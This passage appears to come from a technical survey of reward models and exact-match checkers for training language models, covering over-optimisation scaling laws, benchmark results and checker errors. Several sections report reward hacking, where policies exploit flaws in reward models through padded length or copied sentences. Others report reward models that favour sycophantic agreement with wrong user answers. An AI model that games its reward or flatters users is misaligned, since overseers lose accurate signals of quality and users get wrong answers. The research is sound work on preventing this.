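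However, the implied score did clearly better than scalar models when both were trained on chat and then judged mathematics and code. The paper leaves the reason open. When trained on mathematics pairs, both kinds of model scored on chat and code close to the 50% expected from guessing. E and F answer the same prompt that was labelled, so the relevant results are those on new wording, which favour a separate reward model.

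### Newer and harder tests

Developers usually test reward models on pairs or small sets of answers whose correct order is already known. RewardBench, the most widely used test, became too easy, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower on its successor, RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues used mostly new prompts from real users, so that models couldn't have met them before, and asked for the best of four answers instead of the better of two. The table shows the leading scalar model in their 2025 results alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google that they prompted to act as a judge:

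| Part of the benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |

A small model trained on preferences beat a leading general model in every area except mathematics, where working through the problem presumably helps. Both were weak at checking whether answers followed instructions such as "answer without the letter u".

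On most benchmarks the better answer would be better for almost anyone, but the answer to the sky prompt has to suit a six-year-old. If the same four answers followed a request from a physics student, B should get the highest score. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether scores change with the request in this way. They had language models answer the same question in four styles and then write, for each answer, a more specific request that only that answer suited. For the question of what armed robbery is, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

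None of the 24 models they tested did well. The best accuracy was 70% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and 49% at choosing from all four answers, where guessing would give 25%. The models often scored the same answer highest whatever the request, or failed to detect what had changed in the request. Zhou and Li had checked that all the answers to the mathematics and code questions were correct, so errors on those questions did not come from a lack of subject knowledge. One weakness of the test is that language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the items.

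Zhou and Li also reworded each request twice and counted how often a model ranked the four answers in the same order all three times. Their best scalar model did so 58% of the time. A general model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank the answers, was just as accurate but kept the same order only 16% of the time. Explicit scores from a scalar reward model in the Tulu 3 family judged 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% for the implied scores of the DPO-trained policy from the same family.

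### Reward models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and outputs its choice as text. In the simplest version, the input contains the prompt and two answers, and training raises the probability of the letter of the answer the person chose. Other versions generate reasoning before the choice, and developers often train them with the exact-match reward described earlier, applied to the final letter.

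*GRAM* (2025) reports a preliminary comparison in which the scalar model did better on test data similar to its training data, and the generative model did better on unfamiliar data. *Think Twice* (2025) shows a similar pattern across three benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a model's scores respond to small changes in content and not to style, so it is the closest of the three to the problem of E and F. RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday use.

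| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 70 billion parameters | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Reasons in two rounds before scoring, 14 billion parameters | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |

The smaller model scored 3 points lower on the oldest benchmark and 15 points higher on RM-Bench. In *RMGAP*, by contrast, scalar models scored higher than generative judges, but most of those judges were general models not trained for judging. These results suggest that written reasoning helps a trained judge with errors of content, and that prompting a large model is no substitute for preference data. Scalar models also need much less compute to run, although, as *RightDiff* (2026) notes, they give no reasons for their scores.

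*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs by having one model write reasoning that a scalar model uses to produce a score. Training rewards reasoning that makes the human choices more probable under the scalar model. The combination reached 82.8% on RM-Bench. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) also treats the reasoning as a hidden step inside the Bradley–Terry model, and warns that ordinary reinforcement learning on the verdict can make a judge generalise less well.

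Reasoning can't supply facts that a reward model lacks. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers, each about 600 tokens long, to questions drawn from Wikipedia, scientific papers and medicine. A language model had written one answer in each pair with the source document and the other without it. A scalar model with 27 billion parameters picked the answer written with the document 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and three judges trained to reason picked it 50% to 54% of the time. The researchers then used 27,000 pairs made in the same way to train a 7-billion-parameter judge to look things up with external tools before deciding, and it reached 91%.

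Part of that gain came from the training pairs rather than the tools, since one of the reasoning judges rose from 54% to 68% after further training on the same pairs without tools. The 91% may also partly reflect skill at recognising text written from a document, whether or not its claims are true. On two outside benchmarks, the tool-using judge averaged 78.5%, about the same as a judge trained on fifteen times as much data. Any encyclopedia would show that F is false, so looking things up is an obvious remedy, but it makes each reward much slower to compute.

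### Turning comparisons into rewards

Reinforcement learning requires a number for each output, but a judge that compares two answers produces only a letter. A common solution is to compare each output with a reference output and use the probability of the winning letter as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RRC* that this wastes much of the judge's ability. Once a judge has written several sentences explaining why one answer is better, the probability of that answer's letter is close to 1, whether the answer is slightly better or far better. The probability also reflects the judge's confidence, not how strongly people would prefer the answer.

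Their method, Ranking-Based Reward Construction, uses the judge only for comparisons and counts the wins:

$$r(x,o_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1[o_i\succ o_j]$$

Here the o's are the outputs in one group and α is a scaling factor. In a group of four, an output that beats the other three gets 3α, and one that beats none gets 0. Judges sometimes prefer the first output to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Wang and colleagues deal with such loops by repeating each comparison several times and looking for the order that agrees with the most verdicts.

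A second version compares each output with a fixed set of answers from a reference model, called anchors, and counts how many it beats. The paper presents anchors as a way to save comparisons, but whether they do depends on the group size and the number of anchors. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 outputs takes 120 comparisons, while comparing each output with 8 anchors takes 128. Anchors do provide a standard that stays the same as the policy improves, unlike a count of wins within the group.

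Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and different rewards, using reward models of the same size:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 27.4% | 6.4% |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% |
| Probability of the judge's verdict | 35.8% | 7.8% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% |
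| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 11.2% |

Counting wins helped on both tests, and most of the gain appeared even without the extra votes. The comparison with the scalar model is harder to interpret because the judges also trained on people's written explanations of their choices, while the scalar model received only the choices. Some of the judges' advantage may come from those explanations.

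A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test doesn't always train a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used stories from Reddit to compare judges that reason before answering with judges that answer immediately. They first trained a large judge on pairs of stories ordered by readers' votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used this judge as a substitute for human taste, both to label the training data for smaller judges and to grade the stories written by policies trained on the smaller judges' verdicts.

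At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reasoning judges agreed with the large judge on fixed pairs of human-written Reddit stories more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy. Partly trained reasoning judges could also produce better policies than fully trained ones that scored higher on the fixed pairs. The stories a policy writes during training differ from the Reddit stories, and a judge's accuracy on the Reddit stories need not carry over to the policy's.

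The finding may not hold for reasoning judges in general. The judges that answered immediately were trained with supervised fine-tuning, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO. The large judge that graded the stories also answered immediately, so it may share some preferences with the smaller judges that did the same. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the grading with a different judge, but the result was inconclusive.

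## How a learned reward model fails under training

A learned reward model can score text unlike anything a person has judged, and some of those scores will be too high. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common whether or not the scores are accurate. Over a long training run, the policy therefore drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

Random error alone would waste some of the training without making the policy worse. Suppose each score is the output's true quality q plus an independent error e, both normally distributed with mean 0. If q and e have the same variance, an output that scores 2 is worth only 1 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, in which the real part of any gain in score is

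$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

This share is always positive, so under these assumptions quality rises whenever the score does. Quality can fall only if the errors change during training.

They change because the policy's outputs move away from the ones people labelled. In the sky example, A has 30 words and the other three answers have between 11 and 21. Fuller answers probably win on many other prompts too, so a reward model could learn to score longer answers slightly higher. Early in training, the policy's answers grow from 15 words to 40, the extra words explain something, and both score and quality rise. Later it writes 200 words. No labeller saw a 200-word answer to this prompt, so the data doesn't show where the benefit of length ends, and the score keeps rising after the answer has become too long to hold a child's attention. Gao and colleagues also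 use length as their example, and had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

During training, the outputs that the reward model has to score change, which is called distribution shift. If the score rises while quality falls, this is over-optimisation, one form of what many papers call reward hacking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes it as a move from interpolation to extrapolation. A good benchmark result gives limited protection because benchmarks mostly contain other models' outputs, while training applies the reward model only to the policy's own, as Razin and colleagues point out.

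### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking the fall in quality with human judgements would take a huge number of labels, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

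They optimised in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

β sets how quickly the gains run out, and both α and β differ between the two methods. Best-of-n reaches its best quality at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting quality at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting quality at 2.7 times that distance. The scores from the small models kept rising well past the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

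Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more labels helped once there were more than about 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their peak quality at almost the same distance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with current models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the models trained on its labels have 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far a developer can safely optimise with M comparisons, which the 2022 work had left without a clean formula. In their theory, the gain in true quality Δ obeys

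$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data give no information about any others. The best a policy can do is find the best relevant response among those 2M, and the maximum of N normally distributed values grows only like √(2 log N).

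This limit therefore rises slowly as comparisons are added. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many candidates.

The theory treats the quality of each response as independent, so it leaves out the generalisation between similar texts that makes a reward model useful. The experimental results still agreed with it. For the smallest reward model, the best gold score reached with M comparisons fitted a curve in √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. A curve in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while one in √M fitted much worse (0.803). Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy rather than training one, so it is still unclear how well the rule applies to reinforcement learning.

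Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies these methods with GPT-4 as the judge and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula above fits their win rates well. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

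### What current reward models overrate

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used grade-school mathematics problems and paired a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct one that was either about as long or padded to nearly 480 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and did worse when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

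All five reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a wrong answer usually lowered its score, even though a hedged error does less harm than a confident one. Adding the same words to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.

To test agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model got right by itself, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

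| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. The second model in the table had the best overall score on RewardBench 2, but a wrong hint from the user changed its verdict on almost a third of the questions it could answer.

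Scores also depended on which language model's style a text resembled. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each text was of a particular language model, compared with other language models, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Wording also affects scores. *reWordBench* (2025), from Meta, transforms the inputs of reward models in ways that shouldn't change the ranking, and reports that accuracy sometimes falls well below chance.

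A policy doesn't always learn the faults of its reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, using the second reward model in the table. The policy's stated confidence and its accuracy on factual questions stayed at their starting levels, even though that reward model penalises hedging. Longer training or a weaker KL penalty might have given a different result.

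### Bad scores, biased labels and split opinions

In the gold-model experiments, the labels were correct by definition, so the reward model could fail only by not reproducing them. With human labels, a reward model can also reproduce the choices accurately and still reward the policy for the wrong outputs.

The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained are the best-known example. After training on 60,000 labels, they copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. However, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the summarisers' output 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% of the time on news articles.

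Copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, compared with 6 and 6 for the starting model. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so the policy may have found the easiest way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, since it doesn't account for labellers preferring the policy's summaries to human-written ones. They suspected that some labellers took a shortcut and checked mainly for copied sentences, which would explain that preference. If so, the reward model learned what the labels contained, and more labels from the same people would only have reinforced it.

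Averaging the preferences of people who disagree can fail a minority of them, even when every label is careful and the fit is perfect. Of the 1,000 imaginary readers of the sky answers, 600 chose A and 250 chose C, so A's fitted score is higher than C's by log 2.4, or 0.88. Suppose the starting model writes A and C equally often. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy writes A about 6,300 (2.4¹⁰) times as often as C. The quarter of readers who wanted C, the short answer, would almost never see it.

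These faults need different checks. If new picks by the same labellers contradict the reward model's scores, the fitted model is wrong. If the picks match the scores but a careful expert disagrees with them, the labels are biased. Disagreement among labellers is visible only when several people label the same prompt.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used both kinds of reward

When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, it rejected learned reward models for reasoning tasks but accepted them for another kind of task. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained only with rule-based rewards. One rule checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran test cases on a program, and another checked the format. The researchers did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had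 observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the models would take a lot of computing and complicate the system.

For general requests such as writing, the researchers had no reliable rule for scoring answers, so they used reward models to capture "human preferences in complex and nuanced scenarios". The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, replaced human labellers and judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. The researchers kept only pairs in which it rated one answer clearly better. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour longer answers.

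DeepSeek limited how long R1 trained with a learned preference reward, because more steps with it could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero trained with rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. R1's final stage had 1,700 steps and used the preference reward only in the last 400.

That final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1% to 87.6% and on Arena-Hard from 75.6% to 92.3%, while its mathematics scores rose by only about two points. A short run against a learned reward may therefore have helped a lot. The Arena-Hard result needs some caution, though, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

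### What exact match copies instead

Fluent or flattering text can't inflate an exact-match reward. Whole-text match rewards only the chosen answer. With final-answer match, a policy gains nothing by making its reasoning sound more confident, as long as the comparison with the reference answer is reliable.

Exact match rewards only the chosen answer, including its faults, so if someone carelessly picks a bad answer, no other text earns the reward. One careless label has little effect on a reward model trained on thousands of picks, because the other labels outweigh it.

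When many labellers share a bias, a learned reward model is more dangerous than an exact-match reward. Suppose 40% of all candidate summaries copy a sentence from the source, but 60% of the chosen ones do. A policy that matched every chosen summary would copy 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to the same choices would score copying above paraphrase, and training against it could push the copying rate close to 100%.

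### Staying close and stopping early

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further from its starting point gave higher rewards but less natural text. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty did no better than stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

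A penalty on distance from the starting model also fails to prevent exploits that require only a small change. Suppose the starting model opens 5% of its answers with "What a great question!" and the reward model overrates that opening by 1 point. Always using it adds log 20, or about 3, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, so the policy still gains about 0.7.

Stopping early requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. During training, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labellers two outputs from the starting model and two from the current policy, and tracked how often the policy won. This can reveal when the score diverges from the labellers' judgments, but not a bias that the labellers share, such as a liking for copied sentences.

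### Fresh labels and ensembles

Collecting new labels on the policy's current outputs addresses distribution shift directly. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their summary reward model 19 times as new labels came in. Labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a fixed set of labels, though for Reddit posts the paper gives the preference rate as 71% in its introduction and 64% in its results table. The researchers warn that training runs varied a lot, so chance may explain part of the difference. The policy trained on fixed labels often wrote inaccurate summaries. But continuous labelling made careless workers harder to catch in time, and the copying policy was trained this way. The researchers recommended collecting labels in large batches instead.

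Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, the estimated score after k rounds is 1 + log k times the single-round score, so three rounds would slightly more than double it. The estimate was not tested, and it assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up.

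Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues found in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) that judges trained on the policy's own outputs produced better policies than judges trained on other outputs. The judges trained on the policy's outputs also beat a larger general model that was only prompted to judge. All the trained judges learned from checkable answers, so the result supports using fresh outputs more than it supports collecting fresh human opinions.

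An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starts. The training system can use the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so that an output needs high scores from all of them to earn a high reward. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles work best against errors that differ between models. If every model learned from the same labels to favour length, they will all overrate the 200-word answer.

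### Removing one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's hidden state h, from which it computes the score u·h. To find a direction for length, they average the hidden states of long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and scale the result to a vector p of length 1. The corrected score is

$$r'(x,y)=u\cdot\big(h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big)$$

On AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-adjusted win rates under best-of-64 sampling improved for four of the five reward models, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed to correct for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage. To reduce sensitivity to wording, *reWordBench* proposes training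 the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Policies optimised with the resulting models won up to 59% of comparisons against those using an ordinary reward model.

Correcting one bias in a reward model can make another worse. In the GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the policy was stable until they subtracted a length penalty from the reward. With the largest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Leaving out expressions of doubt is an easy way to shorten an answer, and reward models tend to give answers without them higher scores.

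Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss this kind of damage. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published length correction that cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and on that comparison four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had been for or against longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward model and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the policies' answers.

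## Short answers, where exact match can work

A developer can score outputs without a learned reward model when the question has a short answer. Suppose a person is shown four worked solutions to the earlier question, the sum of all primes below 20, and marks one as best. Final-answer match uses only that solution's final answer, 77, as the reference and rewards every new output that ends in 77.

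Checking only the final answer ignores anything else the person liked about the chosen solution, such as clear working. If the chosen solution and two of the rejected ones all ended in 77, outputs like any of them would get the same reward. But this method can score solutions nobody has labelled, without a learned model to estimate their quality.

### Extract, normalise, compare, score

The rule-based checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), a paper on models that reason with text and images, is fairly typical. It works in four steps:

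1. Find a marker such as "Final Answer:" in the output and take the text after it.
2. Remove differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces, punctuation and phrases like "Answer is".
3. Compare the result with the reference answer, as numbers if both are numbers, as mathematical expressions if they contain any, and otherwise as text.
4. Give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, although a very close text match may earn part of the reward.

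The numerical comparison comes first because it is the most reliable. Multiple-choice letters and chemical formulas have their own rules, which reduce false positives.

A factual question often has several acceptable answers, such as "USA" and "United States". Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, write the reward for a set 𝒜 of accepted answers as

$$R(a,\mathcal A)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{norm}(a)=\mathrm{norm}(a^*)\text{ for some }a^*\in\mathcal A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

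where a is the extracted answer and norm is the clean-up step, for example putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation.

### Why matches are common

Under whole-text match, the average reward is the probability of one text. Under final-answer match, it is the combined probability of every text that reaches the right answer:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y:\;\mathrm{ans}(y)\equiv a}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

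Any particular 200-token solution may have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, but the policy can still reach the answer 77 in 30% of its outputs. In that case, 94% of groups of 8 outputs contain at least one that reaches 77 and one that doesn't, so nearly every group changes the model. Training then reinforces the policy's solutions that reach 77, whether or not they resemble the one the person marked.

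The sky prompt has no short answer, but a developer could ask whether air scatters red or blue light more. An output that reasons as E does would answer "blue" and get a reward of 1. So would an output that repeats F's story about the sea and concludes that the answer must be blue, and so would half of random guesses. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that whether rewarding flawed reasoning is an error depends on what the developer intended. An output with flawed steps and the right answer is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, but a correct result if only the answer matters.

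### Search agents

The best-known use of final-answer match is in mathematics, but it is also used to train search agents, which are language models that query a search engine and read the results before answering. Both kinds of task remain standard tests for new training methods. For example, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, trained models on mathematics problems and on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

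Wang, Wei and colleagues used the same two sets of questions to examine what an exact-match reward teaches an agent about searching. In 23% of its attempts, their 3-billion-parameter agent answered without searching, repeated a query, or sent a malformed one. Those attempts produced a matching answer 20% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Hard questions may have caused both these search failures and the wrong answers, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that better searching would help.

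The training experiment is better evidence. In the first stage, the agent earned a reward if the documents it retrieved contained an accepted answer. It earned no reward for giving that answer until the second stage. Bad searches fell to 7%, and the agent's accuracy was 8.0% higher than that of strong agents trained only on final answers. A 7-billion-parameter agent gained 5.6%. A single 0 at the end of a long attempt gives little indication of which search went wrong. The earlier string comparison, on the retrieved documents, supplied some of that information.

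### Correct answers that checkers reject

Checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on questions from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct, and its judgments closely matched people's on a sample of 1,000. On the outputs of a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and only 78% on one of the harder datasets. On general-science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

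Exact match rejects some correct answers because their units differ, such as "3 hours" for "180 minutes". Other answers are correct only for some questions. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14, which is an acceptable way to write 1 + π in some exercises and an error in others, so no fixed rule gets both cases right. The paper's system collects a checker's recurring errors and turns them into new rules or instructions, after testing that each change doesn't break cases that worked before.

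In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-examine 226,000 answers that one checker had marked wrong. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct, and when the researchers read 200 of these, they disagreed about one. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

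The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, while the 14% of correct answers missed in Huang and colleagues' tests is a share of correct ones. If the policy is right with probability s, and the checker rejects a fraction f of correct answers but accepts no wrong ones, the share of rejections that are mistaken is

$$\frac{s f}{s f+1-s}$$

If the checker rejects 14% of correct answers (f = 14%), the share of its zeros that go to correct answers is 12% when the policy is right half the time, 25% when it is right 70% of the time, and 56% when it is right 90% of the time. So zeros become less reliable as the policy improves, even if the checker stays the same. Huang and colleagues found that recall also falls for stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers.

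Xu, Li and colleagues also measured the errors during training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult questions, and about 20% of all outputs were correct answers that the checker rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct output for 50% of the prompts, compared with 35% for the language-model judges. Where only the judges found a correct output, every output in the group scored zero, so GRPO had no training signal. The researchers had picked questions with low pass rates, which may have favoured questions whose answers are hard to check, so the figures could be lower on an ordinary mixture.

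### Errors by type of answer

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers without using human or machine judges. Xin rewrote each of nearly 5,000 reference answers in ways that can't change its meaning, so every rejection had to be an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two settings of the same library, math-verify, had the lowest acceptance rates and disagreed with each other on half of the answers.

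With math-verify's default setting, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Just adding a full stop to a matching expression could make the checker reject it. Other weaknesses varied by checker. Math-verify's default setting rejected 37.5% of harmless rewrites of sets but almost none of square roots. A simpler checker that only cleans up and compares strings handled spaces well, but rejected 35% of the rewrites of square roots and 25% of those involving fractions and decimals.

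Xin also found a false positive. One checker allowed a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every one when the correct answer was smaller. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

Models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so Xin's percentages don't estimate what a training run would lose. But they show that "exact match" is a vague description unless the developer names the checker and its settings.

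### What better checking gains

Both groups that measured missed answers also tried to recover them, with similar designs. The rules run first, and a small language model looks again at whatever they reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with and without the second check:

| Reward | Average over six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% |
| Rules only | 55.0% |
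| Rules, then a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% |

The second check lengthened training by about a quarter. It added 3.6 points on general-science questions, where the rules missed more than half of the correct answers. Xu, Li and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% in pass rates. Gupta and Joshi report an average gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points from the same method, with each training step taking 6% longer.

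I find it more striking that training worked so well with the flawed checker. Rules alone accounted for 14 of the 16 points in the table. A missed correct answer wastes part of the training signal, but the policy still improves as long as enough other correct answers earn a 1. However, Aggarwal and colleagues found that a strong model-based checker became much more important when the training data was hard to verify.

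### The J index

A single number summarises how much signal a checker with random errors leaves. Let the false-negative rate be the probability that a good output gets 0, and the false-positive rate the probability that a bad output gets 1. Then

$$J=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index, J. It is the average reward for a good output, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate, minus the average reward for a bad one, which is the false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a checker that is wrong more often than right.

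Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J does in GRPO. After the division by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ. If b is the probability of a bad output, η the learning rate, and training takes very small steps, then in a simple model with only "good" and "bad" outputs

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

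When J is positive, b shrinks towards 0. When J is negative, b grows towards 1, and the model gets worse the longer it trains.

Take 200 outputs, 100 of them good. A checker accepts 86 of the good ones and 1 of the bad ones, so J is 1 − 0.01 − 0.14 = 0.85. The average reward is 87/200 = 0.435, σ is √(0.435 × 0.565) = 0.496, and the gap in advantage is 0.85/0.496 = 1.71. A perfect checker would have a gap of 1/0.5 = 2, so at this point training runs at about 86% of full speed. Other checkers compare as follows, still with half the outputs good:

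| False negatives | False positives | J | Gap in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14% | 1% | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The third row matches the experiment in which Hou flipped 10% of a mathematics checker's verdicts and kept almost all of the gain.

In this theory, errors slow training but don't change its final result, as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. Real training runs stop after a fixed budget, though, so slower learning usually means a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 these runs reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives,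 compared with 20.8 with no errors. The formula for J weights both kinds of error equally, but false positives lower scores somewhat more in practice.

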